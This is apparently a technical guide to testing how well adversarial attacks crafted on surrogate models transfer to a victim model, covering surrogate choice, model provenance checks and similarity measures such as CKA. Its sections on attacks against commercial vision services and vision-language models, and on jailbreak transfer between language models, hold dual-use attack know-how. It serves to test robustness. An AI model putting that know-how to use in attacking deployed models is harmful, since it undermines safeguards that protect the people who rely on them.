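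On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, attacks crafted on 40 checkpoints of one ResNet-18 fooled four targets 99.9% of the time on average. Attacks crafted on 40 fully trained models, ten from each of four architectures, succeeded 98.2% of the time. The checkpoint attack still reached 98.4% when the surrogate trained on 5,000 images and the targets on the other 45,000, so using separate images gave almost no protection. Adding the most overfitted checkpoints made attacks weaker.

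Checkpoints from one training run do not substitute for using different architectures. On ImageNet, attacks built on the ResNet-18 checkpoints fooled vision transformers 33.3% of the time, compared with 37.6% for attacks built on a mixed group of four fully trained models that included two transformers.

### The same recipe is not the worst case

Miller and Vosoughi show that, for ordinary classifiers, an attacker without the victim's weights can build a stronger surrogate than one with the victim's architecture, data and recipe. They tested attacks on ImageNet that used momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. Attacks from a fully trained SENet-18 left another SENet-18 with 5.63% accuracy, while attacks from an undertrained ResNet-18 left it with 2.33%.

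Early stopping did not help against robust models, so their result gives little reason to doubt the 64.2% that Mądry and colleagues measured with an independent copy of their adversarially trained classifier. But when the victim is undefended, testing it with a fully trained copy can make it look considerably safer than it is.

### Choosing when to stop

In an invented example, attacks built on a directly fine-tuned surrogate fool the road-sign classifier 60% of the time. Attacks built on a fully reset surrogate fool it 40% of the time after the planned 90 epochs of training, but 65% of the time if training stops after 35. A tester who stopped at 35 epochs would miss the 20-point drop and might conclude that discarding the checkpoint's weights had achieved nothing.

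Unequal training can also distort comparisons of accuracy. On a 1,000-example version of MNLI, Zhang and colleagues found that a partial reset raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 66.4% after three epochs. With longer training, accuracy was 67.5% without the reset and 68.8% with it, so most of the reset's apparent benefit came from stopping both models too soon.

Three habits help the tester separate the effect of a reset from the effect of training length:

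- Match validation accuracy. Compare surrogates at points where they classify unaltered held-out images about equally well, and where possible match the victim's accuracy too. If a reset surrogate never gets there, say so and don't read its low transfer rate as evidence of safety.
- Report the number of epochs, the learning-rate schedule and the epoch of the saved version. Two surrogates can have the same accuracy after very different amounts of training.
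- Test more than one stopping point. A reasonable minimum is the version with the lowest validation loss and one saved a few epochs after the first large cut in the learning rate.

The early version may be less accurate than the victim, so it does not belong in the matched comparison. It represents an attacker who stops training when attacks transfer best. The tester should choose this stopping point using models other than the victim, as Gubri and colleagues did.

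## Pretraining a surrogate from scratch or finding an independent model

To get a surrogate with different pretrained weights from the victim's, the tester can repeat the whole pipeline from random weights or download a model that somebody else pretrained. Repeating the pipeline takes more compute, but it lets the tester control everything the two models share.

### What a new pretraining run removes

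A surrogate pretrained from scratch shares no weights with the victim, but it may still share the victim's pretraining data, architecture and objective (what the model learns to do in pretraining, such as predicting the next word). If it is a language model, it may also share the victim's tokeniser, which splits text into the units the model reads.

Attacks can transfer well between models that share only their training data and objective. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) computed attacks on a transformer version of CLIP and tried them on other image-text matching models. The attacks succeeded about 84% of the time against a convolutional version of CLIP, but only 32% to 50% against ALBEF. OpenAI trained the two CLIP versions separately, so they share no weights, but it used the same data and objective for both. ALBEF's developers used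 different data and additional objectives. ALBEF may also be harder to fool in general, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of data and objective.

To find out which shared property matters, the tester can change one at a time:

| Property | How to change it alone |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Use a new seed for the weights and keep the data in the same order |
| Data order | Shuffle the data with a new seed and keep the starting weights |
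| Data | Use a different collection of the same size, for the same number of steps |
| Architecture | Use another common design, with the same data and objective |
| Objective | Use the same images, but train the model to fill in hidden parts instead of predicting labels |
| Tokeniser | Split the same text with another tokeniser and train again |

If the target uses a different tokeniser from the source, it may split the attack text differently, so the tester should pass the attack on as text and not as a list of token IDs.

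Every row needs its own pretraining run, so this is practical only with small models. It helps to explain a result, but for the surrogate that represents the attacker, the tester should change, at the same time, everything the attacker would not know.

### What it costs

Small image classifiers take very little compute to train. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) trained 20 of them from independent random weights in about 52 minutes on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. Training on ImageNet takes longer. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), a ResNet-50 took about ten days on one GPU in a server of H100s, the A100's successor. Well-optimised code and more hardware can make training much faster. Stanford DAWN's records show that in March 2020 a team at Alibaba trained a ResNet-50 to the benchmark's target accuracy in 22 minutes, for $7.43.

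Small language models have also become cheap to train. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model that outscored GPT-2 in about three hours on eight H100s, for about $73. According to the instructions for his code, nanochat, this costs closer to $15 on spare cloud capacity.

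Reproducing an established model with its original settings takes longer. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, timed a few training steps of several models and used those times to estimate the length of the full run. The table gives their estimates in days.

| Model | One A100 | Eight A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters (language) | 14 | 2 | 1 |
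| Pythia, 410 million (language) | 50 | 6 | 3 |
| ViT, 325 million (images) | 53 | 7 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt, 390 million (images) | 59 | 8 | 5 |
| RoBERTa, 350 million (language) | 394 | 50 | 23 |

These times assume the fastest settings the researchers could find, which averaged 4.3 times the default speed for the Pythia models. They also surveyed 50 academic researchers, who could typically use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time. Training the smaller Pythia is well within that range, but training RoBERTa is not.

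### A cheap surrogate may be a weak one

A tester on a small budget will usually pretrain a model smaller than the victim, using less data. A low transfer rate is then as hard to interpret as the 14% from surrogate B in the road-sign example, because the surrogate is both weaker and more independent of the victim.

A weak surrogate doesn't always reduce transfer, as Miller and Vosoughi showed with their undertrained classifiers. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that very simple surrogates still produced effective attacks on handwritten digits when trained on only 20% of the surrogate training data. But surrogates that simple can fail on realistic tasks. When Mao and colleagues tried the most complex network from the 2018 study on photographs of ten kinds of object, it was about 15% accurate, where guessing would give 10%.

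A strong model can also be a poor source of attacks. In *VEAttack* (2025), attacks computed on the image encoders of two large vision-language models, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, had little effect on other models. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that a surrogate's accuracy predicted attack success much less well than the smoothness of its loss or the similarity between its gradients and the target's. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by their robustness to white-box attacks and picked one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. The researchers concluded that a surrogate's robustness did not predict how well its attacks transferred.

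Matching the surrogate's accuracy to the victim's is therefore only a minimum requirement, which rules out a surrogate that never learned the task.

### Matching capability on a small budget

The simplest remedy is to keep training the surrogate, or add data, until it is about as accurate as the victim on unaltered inputs. This may be affordable for a road-sign classifier, but it usually isn't for a large language model.

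The tester can then scale the victim down too. Two small pretraining runs that differ only in their random seeds produce checkpoints P and Q. The tester fine-tunes a small victim from P, one surrogate from P and another from Q, all with the same recipe. The three models should be about equally capable, so any difference between the surrogates' transfer rates comes from sharing a checkpoint with the victim or from chance. Repeating the runs can reduce the effect of chance. However, the result describes the small victim, and the full-size one may behave differently.

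A third option is to keep the real victim and train several surrogates of increasing size. The nanochat code makes this easy for language models because the user sets the number of layers and the program calculates the other settings, including the length of training. In this invented example, the road-sign victim is 96% accurate, and the last two columns show two possible test results.

| Surrogate's accuracy | Transfer rate, outcome 1 | Transfer rate, outcome 2 |
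|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12% | 12% |
| 81% | 21% | 20% |
| 89% | 27% | 29% |
| 94% | 28% | 38% |

In outcome 1, the rate has almost stopped rising by the top of the ladder, so a better surrogate would probably not raise it much further. In outcome 2, the rate is still rising, so an attacker with a larger budget might well exceed 38%, and the tester should report that figure as a likely underestimate.

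### Model families that repeat pretraining

Several research groups have pretrained the same model many times with different seeds and released the resulting models. A tester can download these instead of paying for new runs.

| Family | Pretraining runs | Checkpoints saved during training | Main use in a transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 of BERT-Base | 28 for each of five runs | Many equally capable surrogates for a BERT-based victim |
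| PolyPythias | 10 at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters | 154 per run | A ladder of sizes, with repeats at every step |
| Mistral GPT-2 models | 10 across two sizes, 124 and 355 million parameters | 600 per run | Close study of when to stop training |

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) provides 25 models, each pretrained with different starting weights and a different order of training data. One run took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, so pretraining 24 new surrogates would be expensive. With these models, a tester can run the scaled-down experiment without doing any pretraining. The tester fine-tunes the victim from one model, then compares a surrogate fine-tuned from the same model with surrogates fine-tuned from the other 24.

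The MultiBERTs also suit a victim that started from the original BERT, because they have the same architecture and were trained on very similar data but share none of its weights. On most language tasks the original BERT scored within their range, though it beat all 25 on one task and scored below all of them on a question-answering test. The tester should still check that the fine-tuned models are about equally accurate.

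Sellam and colleagues also provide a way to calculate the uncertainty that comes from having only a few seeds, called the Multi-Bootstrap. Suppose the tester has one victim and *n* surrogates from different seeds. The procedure draws *n* surrogates at random with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all, and redraws the test inputs in the same way. It then averages the transfer rates:

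$$\hat\theta^{*}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat L^{*}(S_j^{*})$$

Here *S*\*ⱼ is the *j*-th surrogate drawn and *L̂*\* is its transfer rate on the redrawn inputs. Repeating this about a thousand times gives a set of averages, and the middle 95% of them is a reasonable error bar. With only two or three surrogates, the error bar will be unreliable because there are so few to redraw.

Researchers can also use *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) to separate the first two properties in the table. At 160 million parameters, the release includes three runs that change only the starting weights and three that change only the data. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. At the end of training, models of the same size but with different seeds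 had a κ of about 0.5. They were similarly accurate but often disagreed on individual questions, which is another reason to test several seeds.

Two of the largest PolyPythias, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, had unusual accuracy and sudden jumps in training loss. A tester who picked one of them as the only surrogate could get a misleading result.

All the runs in a family use the same architecture and data source, so only their weights are independent. They therefore can't stand in for an attacker who lacks the victim's data. The models are also small. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, but its developers have not released them.

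### Using somebody else's model

An existing model is often the only affordable surrogate that is as capable as the victim. However, the tester can't control how a downloaded model differs from the victim, and it may differ in data, architecture and objective all at once. The tester also has to check that the model is independent of the victim.

A different name or company doesn't prove that a model is independent. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes how models derived from the same base have spread across organisations. Developers also have a financial reason to hide the connection. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives the example of a startup that fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have pretrained its own, to avoid the licence terms. In a real case, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues,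 2025) confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2.

Vision-language models can share a component even when their developers trained the rest separately. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists the image encoders of several such models. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use CLIP ViT-L/14, while Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL each use a different encoder. An attack computed on LLaVA's encoder and tried on OpenFlamingo is therefore a grey-box attack. An encoder with its own name may still have started from a public one, so the tester should also trace its history.

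The check should cover four kinds of connection:

| Possible connection | Where to look | Can a test of the weights find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same base checkpoint | Model card, technical report, configuration files | Usually |
| Same image encoder | Configuration files, and the encoder's own documentation | Usually, if the tester compares the encoders separately |
| Distillation (one model learned from another's outputs) | Any mention of a "teacher" model | No |
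| Same synthetic training data | Which model wrote the captions, questions or answers | No |

Zhu and colleagues' test for shared weights works because a network's hidden units have no natural order. Shuffling the units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged, so two independent training runs will put similar units in unrelated positions. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. If most of them are, the models almost certainly share an ancestor.

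The researchers tried this on 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and found all 69 related pairs. One pair was Llama 2 and a model that continued its training for another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number Llama 2 was trained on. A second version of the test works across architectures. For example, it identified layers that StripedHyena-7B shares with Mistral-7B.

Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from independent random weights, even if one learned from the other's outputs. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes another weight test, which likewise groups distilled models with independent ones. Passing such a test rules out only shared weights. Distillation can make two models behave alike even if they share no weights, so the tester has to look for it in the models' documentation and behaviour.

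If the candidate's weights are private, the tester can compare outputs. Nikolić and colleagues give two language models the same random prompts and count how often they produce the same next token. They then check whether the two models agree more often than either does with unrelated control models. On more than 600 models, the method found 80–90% of the derived ones, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived. The 10–20% it missed matter most to a tester looking for an independent surrogate, since heavy fine-tuning can hide the connection. False alarms matter less, because two models may agree unusually often after training on similar data, which the tester would also want to know.

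The victim model's developers can also use the order of their own training data to test whether another model was trained independently of theirs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes this test, which is expensive to run.

If the documents leave any of the four questions unanswered, it is safer to choose another model or report the surrogate's independence as unknown. Even a fully independent model may share weaknesses with the victim, for instance if both were adversarially trained.

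### How laboratory surrogates did against real services

All these precautions assume that a laboratory surrogate can predict something about real targets. Mao and colleagues tested this assumption on the commercial image services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu, whose architectures, training data and labels they did not know.

The object-recognition test used surrogates trained on ten ImageNet classes with about 500 images each. The surrogates differed in architecture, depth, whether they were pretrained, and whether their training data was unchanged, augmented or adversarial. Combining these variations with nine attacks gave 180 settings, each applied to the same 200 photographs, for a total of 36,000 adversarial examples. A second test used photographs of faces and asked the services for the person's gender. The perturbation budget was 0.1 (about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0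 to 1), which left faintly visible noise.

To score the results, the researchers matched each service's labels to their own classes by hand and ignored labels below a set confidence threshold. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if no remaining label matched the true class.

Pretraining made the surrogates about 5% more accurate, but it had mixed effects on their attacks. For object classification, it lowered untargeted success by 1.8 percentage points but raised by 2.0 points the rate at which the service gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. For face classification, it raised success by 1.9 points for women and 1.3 for men. Mao and colleagues suggest that simpler tasks benefit more from pretraining. However, they retrained the whole network for faces but only the last layer for objects, so the training method could also explain the difference.

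No architecture was best across the services, and deeper surrogates were not consistently better or worse either. On objects, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did about equally well. Among the VGG networks, the 16-layer version beat the 11-, 13- and 19-layer versions by about 8 points. The best surrogate could therefore be a mid-sized one, which a tester who trained only the smallest and largest would miss.

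Differences between surrogates mattered much less than the choice of service and attack. The service alone accounted for 64.5% of the variation in untargeted success on objects. Adding pretraining and data treatment raised this to 65.6%, and adding the attack raised it to 89.9%. This comparison left out architecture, and all the surrogates were fairly small, so a much stronger surrogate might have made more difference.

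The researchers also tried random patterns that moved every pixel value up or down by the full budget. They drew up to 1,000 patterns for each image and stopped when one fooled the surrogate.

| Service | Average untargeted success, all ResNet settings | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% |

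The random patterns did better than the average attack on every service, partly because some attacks used much less than the full budget. At this budget, much of what looks like transfer may be ordinary damage from noise.

Mao and colleagues compared their results with six conclusions from earlier laboratory studies. One held up, two held up in part and three did not. Two of the failed conclusions were about which surrogates work best, so a surrogate's ranking in the laboratory is weak evidence of its ranking against a real service. The study does show that attacks built on laboratory surrogates can fool real services often enough to be a concern.

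Newer tests of this kind target commercial vision-language models. *ADVEDM* (2025) computed two attacks jointly on four public image encoders (three versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP) and tried them on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. With 100 photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255, success fell from the grey-box setting by about 20% for one attack and 30% for the other, but both still worked fairly often. The developers of these models keep their encoders private, so outsiders can't tell whether the attacks transferred to independent models or to ones related to the public encoders.

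## Checking how different the surrogate is from the victim

A tester who has the weights of both the victim and the surrogate can measure how similar they are before running any attack, by comparing their weights, mistakes, hidden activations or gradients. These measurements often give different results because two networks can differ greatly inside and still behave alike, so all four are worth taking.

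### Distance between the weights

If the two models have the same architecture, the tester can compare them layer by layer. For layer *l*, with weights *W*ₗ in the victim and *W′*ₗ in the surrogate, the relative distance is

$$d_l=\frac{\|W'_l-W_l\|_F}{\|W_l\|_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. A distance of zero means that the layer is identical in both models. This quickly exposes mistakes, such as a layer that the tester meant to train but left frozen.

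A large distance between the weights is much weaker evidence, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Kornblith et al. (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that multiplying a layer's inputs by an invertible matrix doesn't change its output if its weights are multiplied by the inverse. Reordering a layer's units along with their connections also leaves the function unchanged, so the weight distance can be large even when exactly the same images fool both models.

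Weight distance can also fail to distinguish related models from unrelated ones. In Neyshabur and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, two models that started from the same ImageNet weights ended only somewhat closer together than two that started from random weights. However, CKA clearly distinguished the two kinds of pair in the lower layers.

### Agreement on errors

Comparing the models' mistakes works for any pair of architectures, but two accurate models agree on most inputs just by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with Cohen's κ. If the models have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and make their mistakes independently, the expected share of inputs on which they are both right or both wrong is

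$$c_{exp}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

With *c*_obs for the share the tester actually observes,

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate should agree on 82% of images by chance. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

The maximum κ depends on how close the two models' accuracies are. A victim with 95% accuracy and a surrogate with 80% would agree on 77% of images by chance and can agree on at most 85%, so κ cannot exceed 0.35 even if the surrogate repeats all the victim's mistakes. A weak surrogate will therefore look more independent than it is.

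κ is also unreliable when the models make very few mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues used difficult images, such as silhouettes, on which the networks averaged 54% accuracy. For a road-sign classifier that is nearly always right, the tester could use dark or blurred photographs. The researchers also warn that a widely used formula for κ's confidence interval is wrong, and simulate independent models to get the range that chance alone would produce.

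κ uses only whether each answer was right, so it counts two models as agreeing when both are wrong in different ways, such as when one calls a stop sign a speed limit sign and the other calls it a yield sign. It also tends to be high for networks trained on the same data. Geirhos and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers agreed with each other more than people did, whatever their architecture. A κ well above zero is normal for two separately trained classifiers and does not show that they share weights.

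### Similarity of hidden activations

Linear CKA compares what happens inside the models. The tester runs the same *n* images through both and records the activations at one layer of each. These go into two tables, *X* for the victim and *Y* for the surrogate, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's mean, the tester computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

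The numerator is large when the activations of units in one model rise and fall with those in the other. Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator also measures whether pairs of images with similar activations in one model have similar activations in the other, so the two layers can have different numbers of units.

In a small invented example, the victim and the surrogate have two units each and are run on the same four photographs of road signs. One unit in each model responds to the sign's shape. The other responds to colour in the victim and to lighting in the surrogate.

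| Photograph | Victim: shape | Victim: colour | Surrogate: shape | Surrogate: lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round, red, day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round, blue, night | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Triangular, red, night | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Triangular, blue, day | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Every column already has a mean of zero. To fill in *Y*ᵀ*X*, multiply each surrogate column by each victim column, row by row, and add up the products. The two shape columns give 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the other three combinations give 0:

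$$Y^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^{\top}X=Y^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The numerator is 4² = 16. Each norm in the denominator is √(4² + 4²) = √32, so the denominator is 32 and CKA is 16/32 = 0.5. This fits the set-up, where the models share one of their two features.

If the surrogate's shape unit doubles its output and the next layer halves the matching weight, the surrogate's answers don't change. But the numerator becomes 8² = 64, the surrogate's norm becomes √(16² + 4²) ≈ 16.5, and CKA rises to 0.69. CKA ignores rotations and uniform rescaling, but it gives more weight to features that vary more.

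A low score can therefore come from differences that do not matter to an attacker. For example, Gupta and colleagues' networks had different internal representations but gave identical answers. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a related finding by Davari and colleagues that CKA changes when part of the data shifts in activation space, even if the classes remain just as easy to separate.

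A CKA score can be high because the tester used too few images. The score for two unrelated layers of *p* random units each is about *p*/(*p* + *n*), where *n* is the number of images. With 2,048 units, that is 0.80 for 500 images and 0.09 for 20,000. The effect is smaller for real units, which are correlated with each other, but the tester should still either use many more images than units or apply a corrected formula. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) deals with this problem.

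### Alignment of input gradients

The measurement closest to the attack itself is the cosine of the angle between the two models' input gradients. With *g*ₛ for the source's gradient and *g*ₜ for the target's, averaged over *N* unaltered inputs,

$$\bar R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{g_s(x_i)\cdot g_t(x_i)}{\|g_s(x_i)\|_2\,\|g_t(x_i)\|_2}$$

The score is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, but small values still matter. In an image with 150,000 pixel values, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.05 is far above chance. It may also be enough for an attack to work. If the target's loss rises linearly, a transferred attack with a cosine of 0.05 raises it as much as a white-box attack with a twentieth of the budget, and many undefended classifiers fail at budgets that small.

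The cosine suits attacks that limit the total squared change to an image. For FGSM, which limits the change to each pixel, the matching score is

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})\,g_{t,i}}{\sum_i |g_{t,i}|}$$

A score of 0.2 means that the signs agree on 60% of the target's gradient, counting each pixel by its size.

Both scores measure the gradients only at the original image. A multi-step attack soon moves away from that image, and the gradients may agree better or worse where it ends up.

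### What the gradients leave out

Demontis, Melis and colleagues, in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain why no similarity score can determine the transfer rate by itself. They approximate the target's loss as a straight line near the original image. If the attack can change the image by a total distance of ε, it moves the whole distance along the source's gradient, and the target's loss rises by

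$$\Delta L\approx\epsilon\,\frac{g_s\cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|_2}=\epsilon\times\underbrace{\|g_t\|_2}_{S}\times\underbrace{\frac{g_s\cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|_2\,\|g_t\|_2}}_{R}$$

*S* is the size of the victim's gradient, and *R* is the cosine between that gradient and the surrogate's. A white-box attack has *R* = 1, so *R* is the fraction of the white-box increase in loss that transfers. *S* depends only on the victim. If two victims have the same cosine with a surrogate but one has a gradient five times as large, the same attack raises that victim's loss five times as much.

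The third factor belongs to the source alone. It is the variance of the source's loss at a given attack point when the tester retrains the source on different samples of the same kind of data:

$$V=\mathbb{E}\big[L^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L\big]^2$$

If *V* is high, the peak the attack found may exist only in that training run, and the attack is less likely to work on other models. Measuring *V* takes a lot of compute because it requires training several surrogates. Demontis and colleagues used ten training sets.

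They tested these ideas on pictures of the digits 8 and 9, with 5,900 training images for the targets and another 5,900 for the surrogates. They trained a simpler and a more complex version of several kinds of classifier. The simpler versions had smaller gradients and a lower *V*. They were harder to fool and, on average, better surrogates. *R* correlated significantly with the damage from a transferred attack as a fraction of the white-box damage, but they call it "only a relative measure" of transfer because the size of the target's gradient also matters.

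*S* and *V* can be compared only between models that use the same learning algorithm. In the digit experiment, a logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool.

Simpler, smoother surrogates are not always better either. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found that adversarially training a surrogate with a small budget improved its attacks, while a large budget made them worse. Larger budgets kept smoothing the surrogate's loss but also made its gradients less similar to the target's. A change in training can thus improve one factor and harm another, which is one reason attacks can transfer poorly between two models with the same architecture.

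### Suggested cut-offs for CKA

Cox and Bunzel use CKA to choose a mix of similar and dissimilar surrogates, and recommend more than two in total, preferably at least five. They suggest cut-offs of about 0.55 for high similarity and 0.35 for low, because most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. They did not test these cut-offs or the rest of their procedure.

The range comes from Klause and Bunzel (2025), who compared 20 public image classifiers in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. They averaged CKA over pairs of layers to get one score for each pair of networks. The average score was 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so both suggested cut-offs are two standard deviations from the average. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, only four or five of the 190 possible pairs would pass each cut-off. A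 tester with one victim and 19 candidates might therefore find no surrogate that passes either.

Averaging also hides most of the variation. Scores for individual pairs of layers ran from 0.02 to 0.99. Klause and Bunzel tried a version that compares only layers at similar depths, which widened the range of average scores to 0.40–0.75. Cox and Bunzel suggest cut-offs of about 0.7 and 0.45 for this version.

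The cut-offs may not suit other networks or other ways of averaging. Neyshabur and colleagues trained two X-ray classifiers with the same architecture and training images, both starting from the same ImageNet weights. The two classifiers' similarity averages 0.53 over the five matching parts of the network, which would narrowly miss the cut-off for high similarity. Two other models, which also shared an architecture and training images but started from random weights, scored below 0.05 throughout and would count as very dissimilar.

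Klause and Bunzel had mixed results, although Cox and Bunzel say that this earlier study showed CKA to be effective for estimating the success of black-box attacks. Klause and Bunzel found no consistent correlation between similarity and transfer. Their most similar pair, SqueezeNet and MNASNet, had some of the lowest transfer rates. They also trained a decision tree to predict transfer from similarity and the number of layers in each network. For targeted attacks that need no gradients, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point. For all untargeted attacks together, it did worse than always guessing the average.

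The successful predictions are less impressive than they look because the transfer rates for those attacks hardly varied between networks. The tree may also have used the number of layers to recognise individual networks and learn which were easy to fool. The underlying transfer rates are odd too. Targeted PGD succeeded on other networks 75% of the time and untargeted PGD only 46%, the reverse of what most studies find. A tester can borrow Cox and Bunzel's idea of covering a range of similarities, but needs to check the numbers on the models at hand.

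### Similarity between language models

The evidence for language models is stronger, though it uses a different score. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in its internal representations. With *G* and *G′* for the lists of neighbour pairs in two models, the similarity is

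$$m=\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}$$

which is the number of neighbour pairs that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either.

They then tested a fixed set of 10,329 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model give answers its safety training should prevent. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 1. They measured a jailbreak's strength by its average score on the source model, and counted it as successful on the target if at least one of the target's answers scored 0.5 or higher.

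The researchers used AUROC to measure how well an attack's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. Here, AUROC is the probability that an attack that worked on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed. They averaged it over both directions of transfer for each pair of models. No pair with high similarity had a low AUROC, but some pairs with low similarity had a high one, so a low similarity score is poor evidence that attacks will not transfer. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

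The comparison shows that attack strength on one model is a good guide to which attacks will work on a similar model. It doesn't show how many will work, because AUROC measures ranking rather than transfer rate. If only 1% of attacks work on the target but they are the strongest 1% on the source, AUROC is close to 1.

Angell and colleagues also raised similarity deliberately. They trained three source models to imitate a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve each source's safety training, they included some of its own refusals. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. In all three pairs, attacks that were strong on the source then worked better on the target. Training on the target's answers may have changed the source in other ways too, so similarity may not be the only cause. But the score did detect a connection between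 the models that a test for shared weights would miss.

CKA predicts transfer less consistently. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein et al., 2026) compared it with transfer rates for 13 language models and found a rank correlation of +0.91 for pairs in the same family and −0.34 for pairs in different families. Within a family, attacks tended to transfer better between more similar models, but across families the relationship was weaker and reversed.

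The measured similarity can also depend heavily on the choice of inputs. Wertheizer and colleagues trained models to lower their CKA with another model on harmful prompts. In one pair, CKA fell by 0.63 on those prompts but changed by only 0.01 on harmless ones. A tester who used only harmless prompts would have seen almost no change.

Similarity scores of different types are not interchangeable. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two models can rank all the distances between inputs in the same order, and so agree on every input's neighbours, but still fail a CKA test. A neighbour score of 0.42 does not indicate the same degree of similarity as a CKA of 0.42, and a cut-off set for one cannot be applied to the other.

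### Avoiding a circular test

Choosing surrogates by their similarity to the victim can determine the test result in advance. If attacks transfer less between dissimilar models, as Cox and Bunzel assume, a tester who keeps only dissimilar surrogates will get a low transfer rate, however vulnerable the victim is.

In an invented example, a tester builds five surrogates for the road-sign classifier. All of them fit an attacker who knows only the task.

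| Surrogate | CKA with the victim | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 27% |

The average transfer rate across the five surrogates is 37%. It falls to 25% if the tester counts only the two whose similarity to the victim is below 0.40. The attacker could have built any of the five and has no reason to prefer those two, so the lower figure is not more rigorous, though it may look that way.

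The problem is worst with gradient cosine. For a small one-step attack, the cosine and the size of the target's gradient largely determine the damage, so choosing surrogates with a low cosine is almost the same as choosing them by transfer rate. Wertheizer and colleagues' training method shows how severe the problem could be with CKA. It cut the success rate of attacks transferred from other models to Mistral-7B from 36% to 1.1%. They designed it as a defence, but a tester could train a surrogate this way, run attacks built on the victim against it, and report almost no transfer while learning nothing about other people's models.

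The tester can avoid this by using the threat model to decide which surrogates qualify, based on how they were made, and then using the similarity scores to check that history. Before running any attack, the tester writes down the similarity measure, the layers, the inputs and a cut-off above which a surrogate looks suspiciously close to the victim. The tester can set the cut-off by scoring pairs of models known to share a checkpoint and pairs known not to, then choosing a value between the two groups.

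The tester should investigate any surrogate whose similarity to the victim is above the cut-off. If the tester finds that the two models share an undisclosed checkpoint, the surrogate should be used to represent a different attacker who has that checkpoint. If the tester finds no connection, the surrogate stays in the test, because a real attacker's model might be just as similar to the victim.

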